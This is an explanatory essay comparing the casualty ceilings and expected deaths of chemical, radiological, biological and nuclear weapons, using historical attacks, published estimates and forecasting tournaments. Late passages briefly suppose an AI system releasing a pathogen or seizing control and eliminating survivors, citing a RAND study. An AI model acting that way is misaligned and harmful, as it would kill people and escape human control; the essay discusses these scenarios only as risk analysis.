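Mirror bacteria might also struggle. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they would find fewer nutrients they could use. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have said that the reversed structure might make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells but easier to escape immunity. Nobody can observe which effect would dominate, so any judgment rests on inference from ordinary biology.

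The scientists who gave the warning thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports their view that current technology cannot produce them. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University who works on mirror-image molecules, supports caution but doubts that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018 but now oppose such research unless compelling evidence shows the risks are acceptable.

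The warning has since reached governments and international bodies. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued its own in 2026, according to kz24.news, and scientists and policy experts met in Singapore that September to discuss the danger. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to focus on prevention and treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Most proposals would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

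## Where chemical weapons and non-spreading biological agents fall

The toll of a chemical weapon or a non-transmissible biological agent depends mainly on how much material an attacker releases and how many people come into contact with it. Neither spreads from person to person, so an attack has no period of spread like the one in which caution, vaccines and immunity limit a pandemic. In this respect both resemble bombs more than epidemics, although governments often group chemical and biological weapons together, as do some AI companies.

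### A dose for every victim

A poison kills people only if enough of it gets into their bodies. If an attacker releases a quantity Q and a lethal dose is d, the material contains Q/d lethal doses, and it cannot kill more people than that. The actual toll is:

deaths = s × Q/d

Here, s is the share of the material that reaches people as lethal doses. It can't exceed one, and in practice it is tiny, because most of the material never enters anyone's body and some victims take in far more than a lethal dose. The chemical thins out as it mixes with the air, then settles or breaks down, and nothing replaces it.

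The First World War shows how small s can be. According to *Trauma-toxicology*, armies used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million. That is about 1.4 tons per death, and Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, also gives an average of more than a ton. Because a lethal dose is a tiny fraction of that, nearly all of the gas used did not kill anyone.

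If s stays the same, killing twice as many people takes twice as much material. It often takes more, because some of the extra material reaches people who already have a lethal dose. It can take less if the first release was so thin that most people took in slightly too little to harm them. The upper limit, Q/d, always rises in proportion to the quantity.

Enough chemical weapons could therefore kill very many people, though the same is true of any weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) concludes that an attacker would need great quantities of chemical agents to approach the lethality of nuclear or biological weapons. Enemark objects that this is equally true of ordinary bombs. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed an estimated 100,000 people in a single night, slightly more than gas killed in all of the First World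 War.

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky drew the same conclusion about the category in *Dismantling the Concept of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998), writing that chemical weapons are "many orders of magnitude" less lethal by weight than nuclear weapons. He thought "weapons of terror" might be a better name for them. The Office of Technology Assessment also had doubts about calling them weapons of mass destruction, although it included them in a report with that title.

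People can also do more to protect themselves from a poison than from a nuclear explosion. Masks, shelter and evacuation reduce deaths if the warning comes in time. The Office of Technology Assessment expected chemical weapons to kill fewer well-protected people than conventional explosives would. These protections make the death toll of a chemical attack hard to predict, but mostly by lowering it.

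### Replication inside a victim and between victims

The Office of Technology Assessment distinguishes "infectious" agents, which multiply within the infected person, from "contagious" ones, which spread from one person to another. Only spread between people removes the limit that the quantity of agent sets on casualties. Anthrax is infectious but not contagious, so that limit still applies to it.

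An attacker needs much less material when the agent multiplies inside the body. Ten doublings turn one bacterium into about a thousand, and twenty into about a million, so most of the bacteria that make a victim ill grew inside that victim. Gregory Koblentz, writing on the website Rorotoko about his book *Living Weapons*, also says that a small amount is enough because pathogens replicate in a host.

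In the formula for poisons, this makes the dose d much smaller, so the same weight contains many more lethal doses, but the quantity Q still limits the toll. If an attacker exposes 1,000 people to anthrax, the bacteria may multiply enormously in each of them, but they won't spread from those people to anyone else. Anthrax spores can persist in the environment for decades, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, so some people may come into contact with them long after the attack, but the toll is still limited to the people the spores reach.

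Toxins do not replicate, so the amount in a victim's body does not grow after exposure. A very potent toxin has a small d, but its toll is limited in the same way as any other poison's. Toxins legally count as both biological and chemical weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both ban them.

Some agents spread between people, but too poorly to sustain an epidemic. Suppose that each case infects R0 others on average and that R0 is below one. One initial case then leads to R0 cases in the next generation, R0² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, including the initial case, is:

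1 + R0 + R0² + R0³ + … = 1/(1 − R0)

An R0 of 0.1 gives about 1.1 total cases for each initial infection, an R0 of 0.5 gives two, and an R0 of 0.9 gives ten. At any fixed R0 below one, infecting a hundred times as many people at the start still leads to a hundred times as many cases. The quantity released therefore still limits the number of cases, although an agent with an R0 just below one could infect many more people than the attacker exposed. When R0 reaches one, the sum becomes infinite. Above one, the formula no longer applies, and the size of the population limits the epidemic instead.

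The Office of Technology Assessment writes that the biological agents usually considered for warfare were infectious but not contagious. Contagious agents appealed less to governments because an epidemic might develop too slowly to help an army, spread back to the attacker's own population, or harm countries outside the war. Contagion causes these drawbacks and also raises the casualty ceiling, because the attacker doesn't need to supply the whole quantity of the agent and so can't limit the toll by supplying less. The Office of Technology Assessment also observed that a terrorist might not care about such drawbacks.

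The best-known comparisons of biological and nuclear weapons are about anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, so they don't estimate how many people a transmissible agent could kill.

### Published estimates for single attacks

The World Health Organization (WHO) made one of the earliest of these estimates in 1970. According to Enemark, it calculated that an anthrax attack on a city of five million would cause 250,000 casualties, of whom 100,000 would die without treatment. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* gives WHO's estimate as 125,000 infections and 95,000 deaths. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the calculation. Their death tolls are similar, but deaths make up 40% of casualties in the first and 76% of infections in the second.

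Two later comparisons also covered chemical and nuclear weapons. In *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1991), Steve Fetter, then at the University of Maryland, used the German V-2 as his baseline. This conventionally armed missile killed an average of about five people each time one landed in London. Fetter estimated that a Hiroshima-size nuclear warhead would be about 10,000 times as deadly as high explosives on the same missile. A chemical warhead could kill as many people as dozens or hundreds of conventional missiles, and an anthrax warhead could cause casualties on the scale of a small nuclear weapon.

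The Office of Technology Assessment estimated deaths from a single missile, and from a larger attack under several sets of conditions, in a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre. The table gives Fetter's multiples as deaths, assuming that a conventional missile kills five people.

| Weapon | Fetter, one missile | Office of Technology Assessment, one missile | Office of Technology Assessment, larger attack |
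|---|---|---|---|
| High explosive | about 5 | — | — |
| Chemical | about 100 to 1,000 or more | 60 to 200 | 300 to 8,000 |
| Anthrax | similar to a small nuclear weapon | 30,000 to 100,000 | 130,000 to 3 million |
| Nuclear, Hiroshima-size | about 50,000 | 23,000 to 80,000 | — |
| Nuclear, one megaton | — | 570,000 to 1.9 million | — |

The studies rank the weapons in the same order. In the Office of Technology Assessment's single-missile estimates, an anthrax warhead kills hundreds of times as many people as a chemical warhead, and roughly as many as the Hiroshima bomb. In the larger attack, the highest figure for anthrax is more than 50% higher than the highest figure for a one-megaton bomb.

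The ranges are very wide, however. The anthrax estimates run from 30,000 to three million, a factor of 100. Population density accounts for a factor of about 3.3, and the larger quantity in the second attack for another 3.3. The remaining factor of about nine comes from other assumptions about how the attack would go. The sarin estimates span a factor of more than 130, with about 12 left after accounting for density and quantity.

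The ranges for the two nuclear weapons come almost entirely from population density, so they look more certain than they are. Terrain and fire also had large effects at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the nuclear estimates can at least be compared with a real event, whereas nobody has ever observed a large anthrax attack on a city. Glasstone and Dolan's figure of 68,000 deaths at Hiroshima falls within the estimated range of 23,000 to 80,000.

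The highest estimate for anthrax also depends on a very large, crowded city. At 10,000 people per square kilometre, three million deaths would require about 300 square kilometres full of unprotected people. According to Enemark, the Office of Technology Assessment had in mind a city the size of Washington, but only about 600,000 people lived there in 1990. A toll of three million is therefore possible in one of the world's largest cities but would not be typical of an American one.

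Enemark thinks officials and academics have relied far too heavily on these estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment said they rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", and Enemark complains that people who cite the numbers usually leave this out. He compares the caveat to admitting that the figures were made up. The comparison goes too far, because the figures come from a model with stated inputs, and anyone who disagrees with an input can change it. His criticism of the lack of data is fairer, because without data we can't know which inputs are realistic.

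As an example of how such numbers can grow in public debate, he cites William Cohen, the US Defense Secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Such claims rest on the assumption that nearly every lethal dose would reach a different person. If deaths were proportional to the quantity of anthrax, even the Office of Technology Assessment's deadliest case would imply far fewer deaths from a bag of that size.

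Medical treatment would also lower the toll. WHO's estimate of 100,000 deaths assumes that patients get no treatment, but antibiotics can treat anthrax. Symptoms usually take days to appear, and a nuclear blast allows no comparable delay in which to prevent deaths. A city might save many of those exposed to anthrax if it discovered the attack quickly and had enough drugs, but it would save fewer if its hospitals were overwhelmed or it discovered the attack only when people fell ill.

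Fetter's baseline also shows how much warning can matter. Each V-1, an earlier German weapon, hit London with about the same energy as a V-2 but killed only 2.2 people on average, mostly because it was slow enough for people to take cover. Averages can also mislead, since the 38 or so missiles Iraq fired at Israel in 1991 directly killed one person.

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that biological weapons could in principle exceed the killing power of nuclear weapons "pound for pound". This compares them by weight, and the estimates behind it are for an agent that does not spread. They support a casualty ceiling for one anthrax attack that might approach or exceed that of one large nuclear weapon. They do not cover pandemics, so they do not support putting biology first on the grounds that pathogens have no cap on their toll.

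### Deaths from past attacks and accidents

Past use of chemical weapons allows some of these estimates to be tested. Gas in the First World War injured far more people than it killed. Enemark reports that only 2% to 3% of soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, and that gas caused less than 1% of battle deaths. The totals in *Trauma-toxicology* imply that about 6% of those gassed died, perhaps because they cover more than the Western Front. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes about 50,000 Iranian casualties to Iraqi chemical weapons in the war of 1980 to 1988, but that figure may likewise greatly overstate the number of deaths.

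The deadliest known chemical attack on a town took place near the end of that war, in March 1988, when Iraqi forces killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. They used conventional weapons as well as chemical ones, so gas may not have caused all the deaths. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The US government put the deaths at 1,429, while French intelligence could confirm at least 281.

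Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, far fewer than died at Halabja, even though it took place in crowded trains. That difference is to be expected if the death toll depends on the quantity of poison, since a state can produce and release far more than a cult. But the two attacks also differed in almost every other respect, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of quantity.

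An industrial accident killed about as many people as the worst of these attacks. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked tens of tonnes of toxic gas into the city at night. The state government attributed about 3,800 deaths to the leak, and some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. Bhopal suggests the ceiling for a single large chemical release is in the thousands, or perhaps the low tens of thousands. This is consistent with the death toll at Halabja and with the Office of Technology Assessment's highest estimate, 8,000 deaths.

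Known anthrax releases have killed far fewer people than the estimates for an attack. In 1979 a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the air and killed around 70 people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 17 people and killed five. The highest estimate for one attack, three million deaths, is more than 40,000 times the toll at Sverdlovsk.

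Other biological attacks by individuals and small groups have killed almost nobody. In 1984, followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed none of them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 review that listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person, and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Of the bioterrorism incidents, only the 2001 letters killed anyone.

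Japan's programme in China during the 1930s and 1940s is the main exception. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that anthrax experiments killed thousands of Chinese people. The victims were captives, so these crimes do not show what a release over a city would do. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions Japanese attacks with plague and other agents that reportedly killed hundreds of civilians and made thousands of Japan's own soldiers ill. Plague can spread between people, so those attacks only partly count as uses of non-spreading agents.

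The gap between the estimates for anthrax and the deaths so far has two possible explanations. Enemark emphasises how difficult it is to use biological weapons and concludes that mass casualties are the least likely outcome of an attack. On this view, the high estimates describe a very rare event. Alternatively, it may be that no one has yet made a serious attempt with a large quantity. The release at Sverdlovsk was an accident and the 2001 letters contained small amounts, so we can learn little from either about the largest toll that a deliberate attack could plausibly cause.

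Aum Shinrikyo provides some support for Enemark's explanation. The cult wanted to kill many people and also planned to use biological weapons, but those plans were ineffective, according to the International Strategy for Disaster Reduction's *Public Health Response to Biological and Chemical Weapons*, which reproduces WHO guidance. One group's failure lowers the probability that the next group will succeed, but it does little to lower the casualty ceiling, because a state or a more capable group might not fail in the same way.

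The ceiling is therefore much less certain for non-transmissible biological agents than for chemical weapons. Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people in one attack, and the models predict about the same. For anthrax, tens of thousands of deaths seem plausible and millions can't be ruled out, but both figures come from calculation.

### The classes in order

Radiological weapons belong near chemical ones because, as the Office of Technology Assessment notes, they poison living things without destroying buildings. The amount of radioactive material released limits the harm, since the material does not increase afterward. That amount could be very large if an attacker damaged a nuclear power plant, which might release far more than a dirty bomb could carry.

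The table starts with the classes whose toll depends on the quantity released and ends with the one whose toll hardly depends on it. The last column gives rough figures for one device or one attack, not for a war.

| Class | What limits the toll | Effect of doubling the quantity | Deaths from one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapons | The amount of radioactive material, which spreads out and decays | Up to about twice the harm | Probably few early deaths; contamination is the main effect |
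| Chemical weapons and toxins | The number of lethal doses that reach people | Usually up to about twice the deaths | Up to about 5,000 on record for chemical attacks; perhaps low tens of thousands |
| Non-transmissible pathogens | The number of people exposed, with a much smaller dose for each | Usually up to about twice the deaths | Around 70 on record for anthrax; 30,000 to 3 million in estimates |
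| One nuclear device | The energy released and the number of people within its reach | About 1.6 times the area of blast damage for double the yield | Tens of thousands on record; millions for the largest devices |
| Transmissible pathogens | The number of people who can catch the disease, and the share of them who die | Almost none once the epidemic is under way | Tens of millions on record for natural pandemics; possibly more |

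## Whether the higher ceiling means more expected deaths

A transmissible pathogen has the highest casualty ceiling of any weapon used once, but it may cause fewer expected deaths than a weapon people are more likely to use. Expected deaths are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability.

### The break-even probability

A hypothetical threat that would kill 100,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening in a given decade has an expected toll of 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 deaths. A second hypothetical threat that would kill 50 million people and has a 0.01% chance has an expected toll of 5,000. The second threat is a hundred times less likely, but its expected toll is five times as high because it would kill 500 times as many people.

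The two would be equal if the larger threat were 500 times less likely than the smaller one:

p₂ = p₁ × D₁/D₂ = 1% × 100,000/50,000,000 = 0.002%

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the smaller and larger threats, and D₁ and D₂ are their death tolls. The larger threat causes more expected deaths than the smaller one if its probability is above 0.002%, or one in 50,000, per decade.

A pathogen's higher ceiling matters a lot in a comparison with one nuclear weapon, which might kill roughly 100,000 people in a city, but little or not at all in a comparison with a nuclear war. Princeton's simulated war causes 34 million immediate deaths, so a pandemic that kills 50 million people would have to be at least 68% as likely as the war to match its expected deaths. If the war also led to the worst-case famine and 5.3 billion people died, the pandemic would have to be about 106 times as likely.

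### How rare attacks dominate the total

A real threat has a range of possible death tolls. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie sorted biological attacks by size in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, using records of crimes, terrorism and state programmes. The last column here is the product of their figures.

| Size of attack | Expected number in a century | Deaths in each | Expected deaths in a century |
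|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Event | 10 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Disasters are a hundred times rarer than incidents but cause a hundred times as many deaths in total, so someone who looked only at the typical attack would miss nearly all of the deaths.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite research that found the sizes of chemical and biological terrorist attacks follow a power law. An attack ten times as large is about a third as likely, so the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^(−0.5). If no attack could kill more than five billion people, the average toll would be about 71,000, the square root of five billion. Only about one attack in 7,000 would kill more than 50 million people, but those attacks would account for 90% of the average.

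An average of 71,000 deaths per attack is hard to believe. Under this formula, every attack kills at least one person and half kill more than four, but only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. The formula may describe casualties rather than deaths, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum Shinrikyo's attack, which killed 14 people, as an example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties. The calculation illustrates a heavy tail well, but it is a poor estimate of expected deaths from terrorism.

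### Reasons to expect few large attacks

Biological attacks by states have also been uncommon and fairly small. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, or about a 20% chance per year. They halve this to 10% because many occurred during great-power wars, which are infrequent. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, though one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000.

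One explanation is that biological weapons are hard to make. Another is that they are bad weapons, which Olvera argues in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, drawing on interviews with people who have worked in laboratories for decades. An attacker cannot aim a virus or decide when it will take effect. To protect its own people beforehand, a state would need to vaccinate them, and a vaccination programme is hard to hide. Most people who want to cause harm have a goal, and a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack will usually serve it better and at lower cost.

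These drawbacks and the risk to the attacker's own people apply mainly to transmissible agents. Contagion therefore raises the possible toll but lowers the chance that anyone will use the weapon, so multiplying a pandemic's casualty ceiling by the historical rate of biological attacks would exaggerate the danger.

Indiscriminate killing also appeals to very few groups. A rebel movement that wants territory needs people to govern, and most terrorists want an audience. Governments have similar reasons to hold back. Several forecasters in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks doubted that a state would gain anything from a weapon it could not direct at an enemy.

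However, the rarity of attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Under a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if something has not happened in n years, one can be 95% confident that its yearly probability is below 3/n, assuming that conditions stay the same. No biological weapon is known to have killed 100,000 people in the past century, so the chance of such an attack is probably below 3% a year. Lowering that limit to 0.01% a decade, the probability in the invented example, would require 300,000 years without one. The historical record is much too short to establish a very low probability, so the case for one has to rest on attackers' motives and abilities.

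### The Soviet programme, apocalyptic groups and accidents

The Soviet Union is the main counterexample to the argument about states. It kept a biological weapons programme until 1992, two decades after it signed the treaty banning such weapons, and devoted part of it to smallpox. Smallpox could have spread back to Soviet citizens, so that danger evidently does not stop every state from developing a contagious weapon.

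It may still stop a state from using one. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union ever attacked anyone with smallpox, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to develop a biological weapon capable of ending humanity. They think a state could have a reason to develop one as a deterrent, since a threat to kill everyone might discourage an attack as nuclear weapons do. Such a weapon would be meant to stay unused, but people worry that nuclear weapons, which are also meant to stay unused, could be used through mistakes or escalation.

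The argument about goals assumes that attackers want something a pandemic would spoil. That is not true of a group that wants to kill everybody, for whom the lack of control over a pandemic is an advantage. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. They also mention R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to protect nature by destroying most of humanity, and the Gaia Liberation Front, which argued in print for human extinction by engineered viruses.

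No group of this kind has come close to succeeding. There have been few of them, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons despite having money and scientists. But even a few such groups matter a great deal when one success could kill so many people. Nobody knows whether the chance that such a group succeeds is as high as one in 10,000 per decade, but if it is, and a success would kill 50 million people, that accounts for the 5,000 expected deaths in the invented example.

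Accidents can kill people without anyone intending harm. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed around 70 people, and a leak of a contagious virus might have spread far beyond the city. Accidents can also happen in research with peaceful aims. A 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, estimated that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that the United States does a quarter of this research, which implies a worldwide chance of 0.008% to 0.4% a year. The same report estimated that a pandemic from an escaped natural influenza strain would kill 4 to 80 million people. Multiplying the worldwide chance by this toll gives about 320 to 320,000 expected deaths a year.

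Laboratory accidents would be a serious cause of death at the upper figure and a negligible one at the lower. Both figures cover only accidents, so a convincing argument that nobody will deliberately start a pandemic would leave this part of the biological risk in place, though it would weaken the case for concentrating on misuse.

### Forecasts of nuclear and biological catastrophe

Nuclear and biological risks are easier to compare when the estimates come from the same project. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting near-term events, and 80 experts in relevant fields. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

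The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The expert figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and seven biorisk specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Forecasters | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% |
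| Catastrophe | Experts in each field | 8% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Extinction | Experts in each field | 0.55% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was five times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen, and experts thought it was almost three times as likely. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median forecast for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biorisk experts. Even with natural pathogens included, the biological total is less than half the nuclear one in each group.

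The superforecasters still ranked nuclear weapons first as a cause of extinction, but the experts ranked engineered pathogens first. The experts' order changed because they thought an engineered-pathogen catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing the extinction forecasts by the catastrophe forecasts puts the chance that an engineered-pathogen catastrophe ends in extinction at about one in three for biorisk experts and one in 80 for superforecasters. For a nuclear catastrophe, the chance is about one in 15 for experts and one in 54 for superforecasters.

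These forecasts give a rough minimum for expected deaths if we assume that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people, or 800 million, and that extinction kills eight billion. The superforecasters' medians then imply about 37 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 and 7 million from engineered pathogens. The experts' medians imply nearly equal numbers, about 104 million and 96 million. If the average catastrophe short of extinction killed more than 800 million people, the nuclear total would exceed the pathogen total by more in both sets of forecasts, because most of the expected nuclear deaths come from such catastrophes.

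Medians from different groups do not combine exactly in this way, but the result counts against ranking biology first on expected deaths alone. One group's forecasts contradict that ranking, and the other's do not clearly support it.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The reversal among experts depends on very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts entered the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and seven answered the final survey. The nuclear specialists were different people, so the reversal may only show that biorisk experts worry more about their own subject. They probably also worry more than most people in their field. The organisers told a reader of Williams's post that they had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. Williams writes that all groups ranked biological risk below the risks from nuclear weapons and AI at both levels, which is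 hard to reconcile with the medians for extinction.

The biorisk experts' answers did not fit together well either. Their median forecast for the period to 2050 was 3.4 biological attacks that each kill at least 1,000 people and zero that kill at least 100,000. That zero is hard to reconcile with a 3% chance of 800 million deaths, although it is compatible with a small chance of a much larger disaster later in the century. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have had in mind routes to disaster that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

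The survey on engineered pathogens was also less thorough than the rest of the tournament. Participants gave only numbers and did not discuss them, because the organisers feared that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas. Participants could argue at length about nuclear risk, and much of their disagreement was about nuclear winter, which also divides the university and weapons-laboratory scientists.

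Discussion may not have helped much anyway. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months. The accuracy of their shorter-term forecasts has not shown whom to believe either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with a forecaster's view of long-term risk.

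Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. If AI makes biological attacks easier, the groups' forecasts of biological catastrophe, made in the same year as their AI forecasts, could be too low for the same reason.

### Estimates of extinction

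Most other estimates concern extinction or something close to it, and most rate biological risk highest. The best known are in the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). According to Hadshar's comparison of his estimates with the tournament's, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics.

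Ord's figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's. He counts any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent collapse that leaves many people alive, and his period is 20 years longer. These differences are too small to explain why his estimate for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction. Their estimates for nuclear war differ by only about a third, so nearly all of the disagreement is about pathogens.

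Two older sets of estimates also rank biological risk above nuclear risk, but with a smaller gap. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, participants' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 2% from an engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear war. A 2015 assessment by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the biological risk at 0.01% and the nuclear risk at 0.005%. The biological risk is twice the nuclear risk in both, but the 2008 probabilities are 200 times as high.

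Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three methods, and their results differ even more:

| Method | Chance of extinction from biological weapons in a century |
|---|---|
| The 2008 conference survey and a lower bound | 0.05% to 2% |
| Pandemics caused by research accidents or misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The second method starts from the chance that risky research causes a pandemic and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. The third extends the power laws to attacks and wars that kill more than five billion people, and assumes that a tenth of these would end in extinction. The estimate for terrorism uses the formula that fits the record of deaths badly, and assumes one attack a year that follows it. Fatal attacks have been perhaps 20 to 40 times rarer, so the estimate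 may be too high by a similar factor.

The paper contains no separate estimate for nuclear extinction, but its assumptions about war allow a comparison for disasters just short of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose that biological weapons would be responsible for about 10% of wars that kill over five billion people, which leaves nuclear weapons responsible for the rest. Although they argue for more work on the worst biological risks, on their figures nuclear war is more than twice as likely to kill five billion people as biological war and bioterrorism combined.

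In a RAND study published in 2025, a team led by Michael Vermeer examined whether AI could cause human extinction at all, without estimating the probability. The team started from the hypothesis that AI could not do so by any means available to it, and tried to disprove this for nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

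They concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system controlled every one. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Fires lit in the places with the most fuel would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. They considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, although isolated communities would be a major obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

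The study supports Ord's ranking but not his probabilities, because it shows only that something could happen, not how likely it is. Many people doubt that a disease could reach everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that even the worst pandemic might miss remote islands or uncontacted tribes in the Amazon. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI system that had already taken control could deal with survivors later. That may be true, but the danger would then come from the loss of control rather than from the pathogen.

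### Why the order changes, and whether it matters

States already have thousands of warheads and plans for using them, so a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without any new weapon. To kill as many deliberately with a pathogen, someone would have to invent or obtain it and want to release it. The order changes for killing the last few per cent of humanity, because a weapon then has to reach people far from any target. Warheads run out, whereas a disease can in principle keep spreading for as long as people remain in contact. The higher biological ceiling therefore matters most at the very top of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

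How much that matters depends on whether future generations count. If only people now alive count, extinction is about ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 10% of them, and the greater likelihood of nuclear catastrophe can offset that difference. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also count future generations. They assume that, without extinction, a population of ten billion would last 1.6 million years, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. If everyone alive today died and lost 50 years of life each, the total loss would be about 4 × 10¹¹ years. Counting future lives therefore makes extinction about 40,000 times worse, so it dominates the calculation at almost any probability.

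On that basis they estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would be at least a hundred times more cost-effective as protection against extinction than as protection against smaller attacks, even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only 1%. Thorstad includes the paper in a series on how such estimates become inflated. The figure of 1.6 million years is open to doubt, because humanity may face many other dangers in that time. If humanity would otherwise last only 10,000 years, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 160.

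Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with future benefits discounted by 1% to 5% a year, which greatly reduces the value of distant generations. On their two lower estimates of the risk, preventing extinction then cost more per year of life than the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for healthcare, but still less than preventing small attacks. Someone who discounts the future can therefore think that large biological attacks deserve more attention than small ones without thinking that they deserve more than nuclear war.

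### Whether small probabilities should guide policy

Many people distrust this kind of reasoning altogether. If a toll is large enough, even a tiny probability produces a large number of expected deaths, so a policy may depend on a guess. The estimates above give good reason for distrust. The highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures for extinction is 12,500 times the lowest. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes, and their answers ranged from fewer than a hundred to tens of thousands.

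Better forecasting may not fix this soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that forecasters learn slowly whether they were right about such risks, and that few short-term events are good proxies for the long-term outcome. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* also calls attempts to quantify these risks speculative. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* was written by someone who normally defers to combined forecasts but could not find one on this subject that looked reliable.

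Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that uncertainty is not reassuring. A very low estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high, because no probability is below zero. Suppose a model estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, or 11 times the model's estimate.

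This is correct, but it does not help to rank disasters, because the same reasoning raises the probability of nuclear winter and of any other disaster that somebody can describe. The result also depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is another guess.

A better reply is that the probabilities are mostly not tiny. The superforecasters' 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 is about 0.01% a year, or once in 10,000 years. The Netherlands has built sea defences to withstand floods that rare, and few people think this irrational. A planner also needs only enough confidence that the probability is above the break-even point, not an exact figure. In the invented example, the two threats would still be equal if the probability were a fifth of the one assumed.

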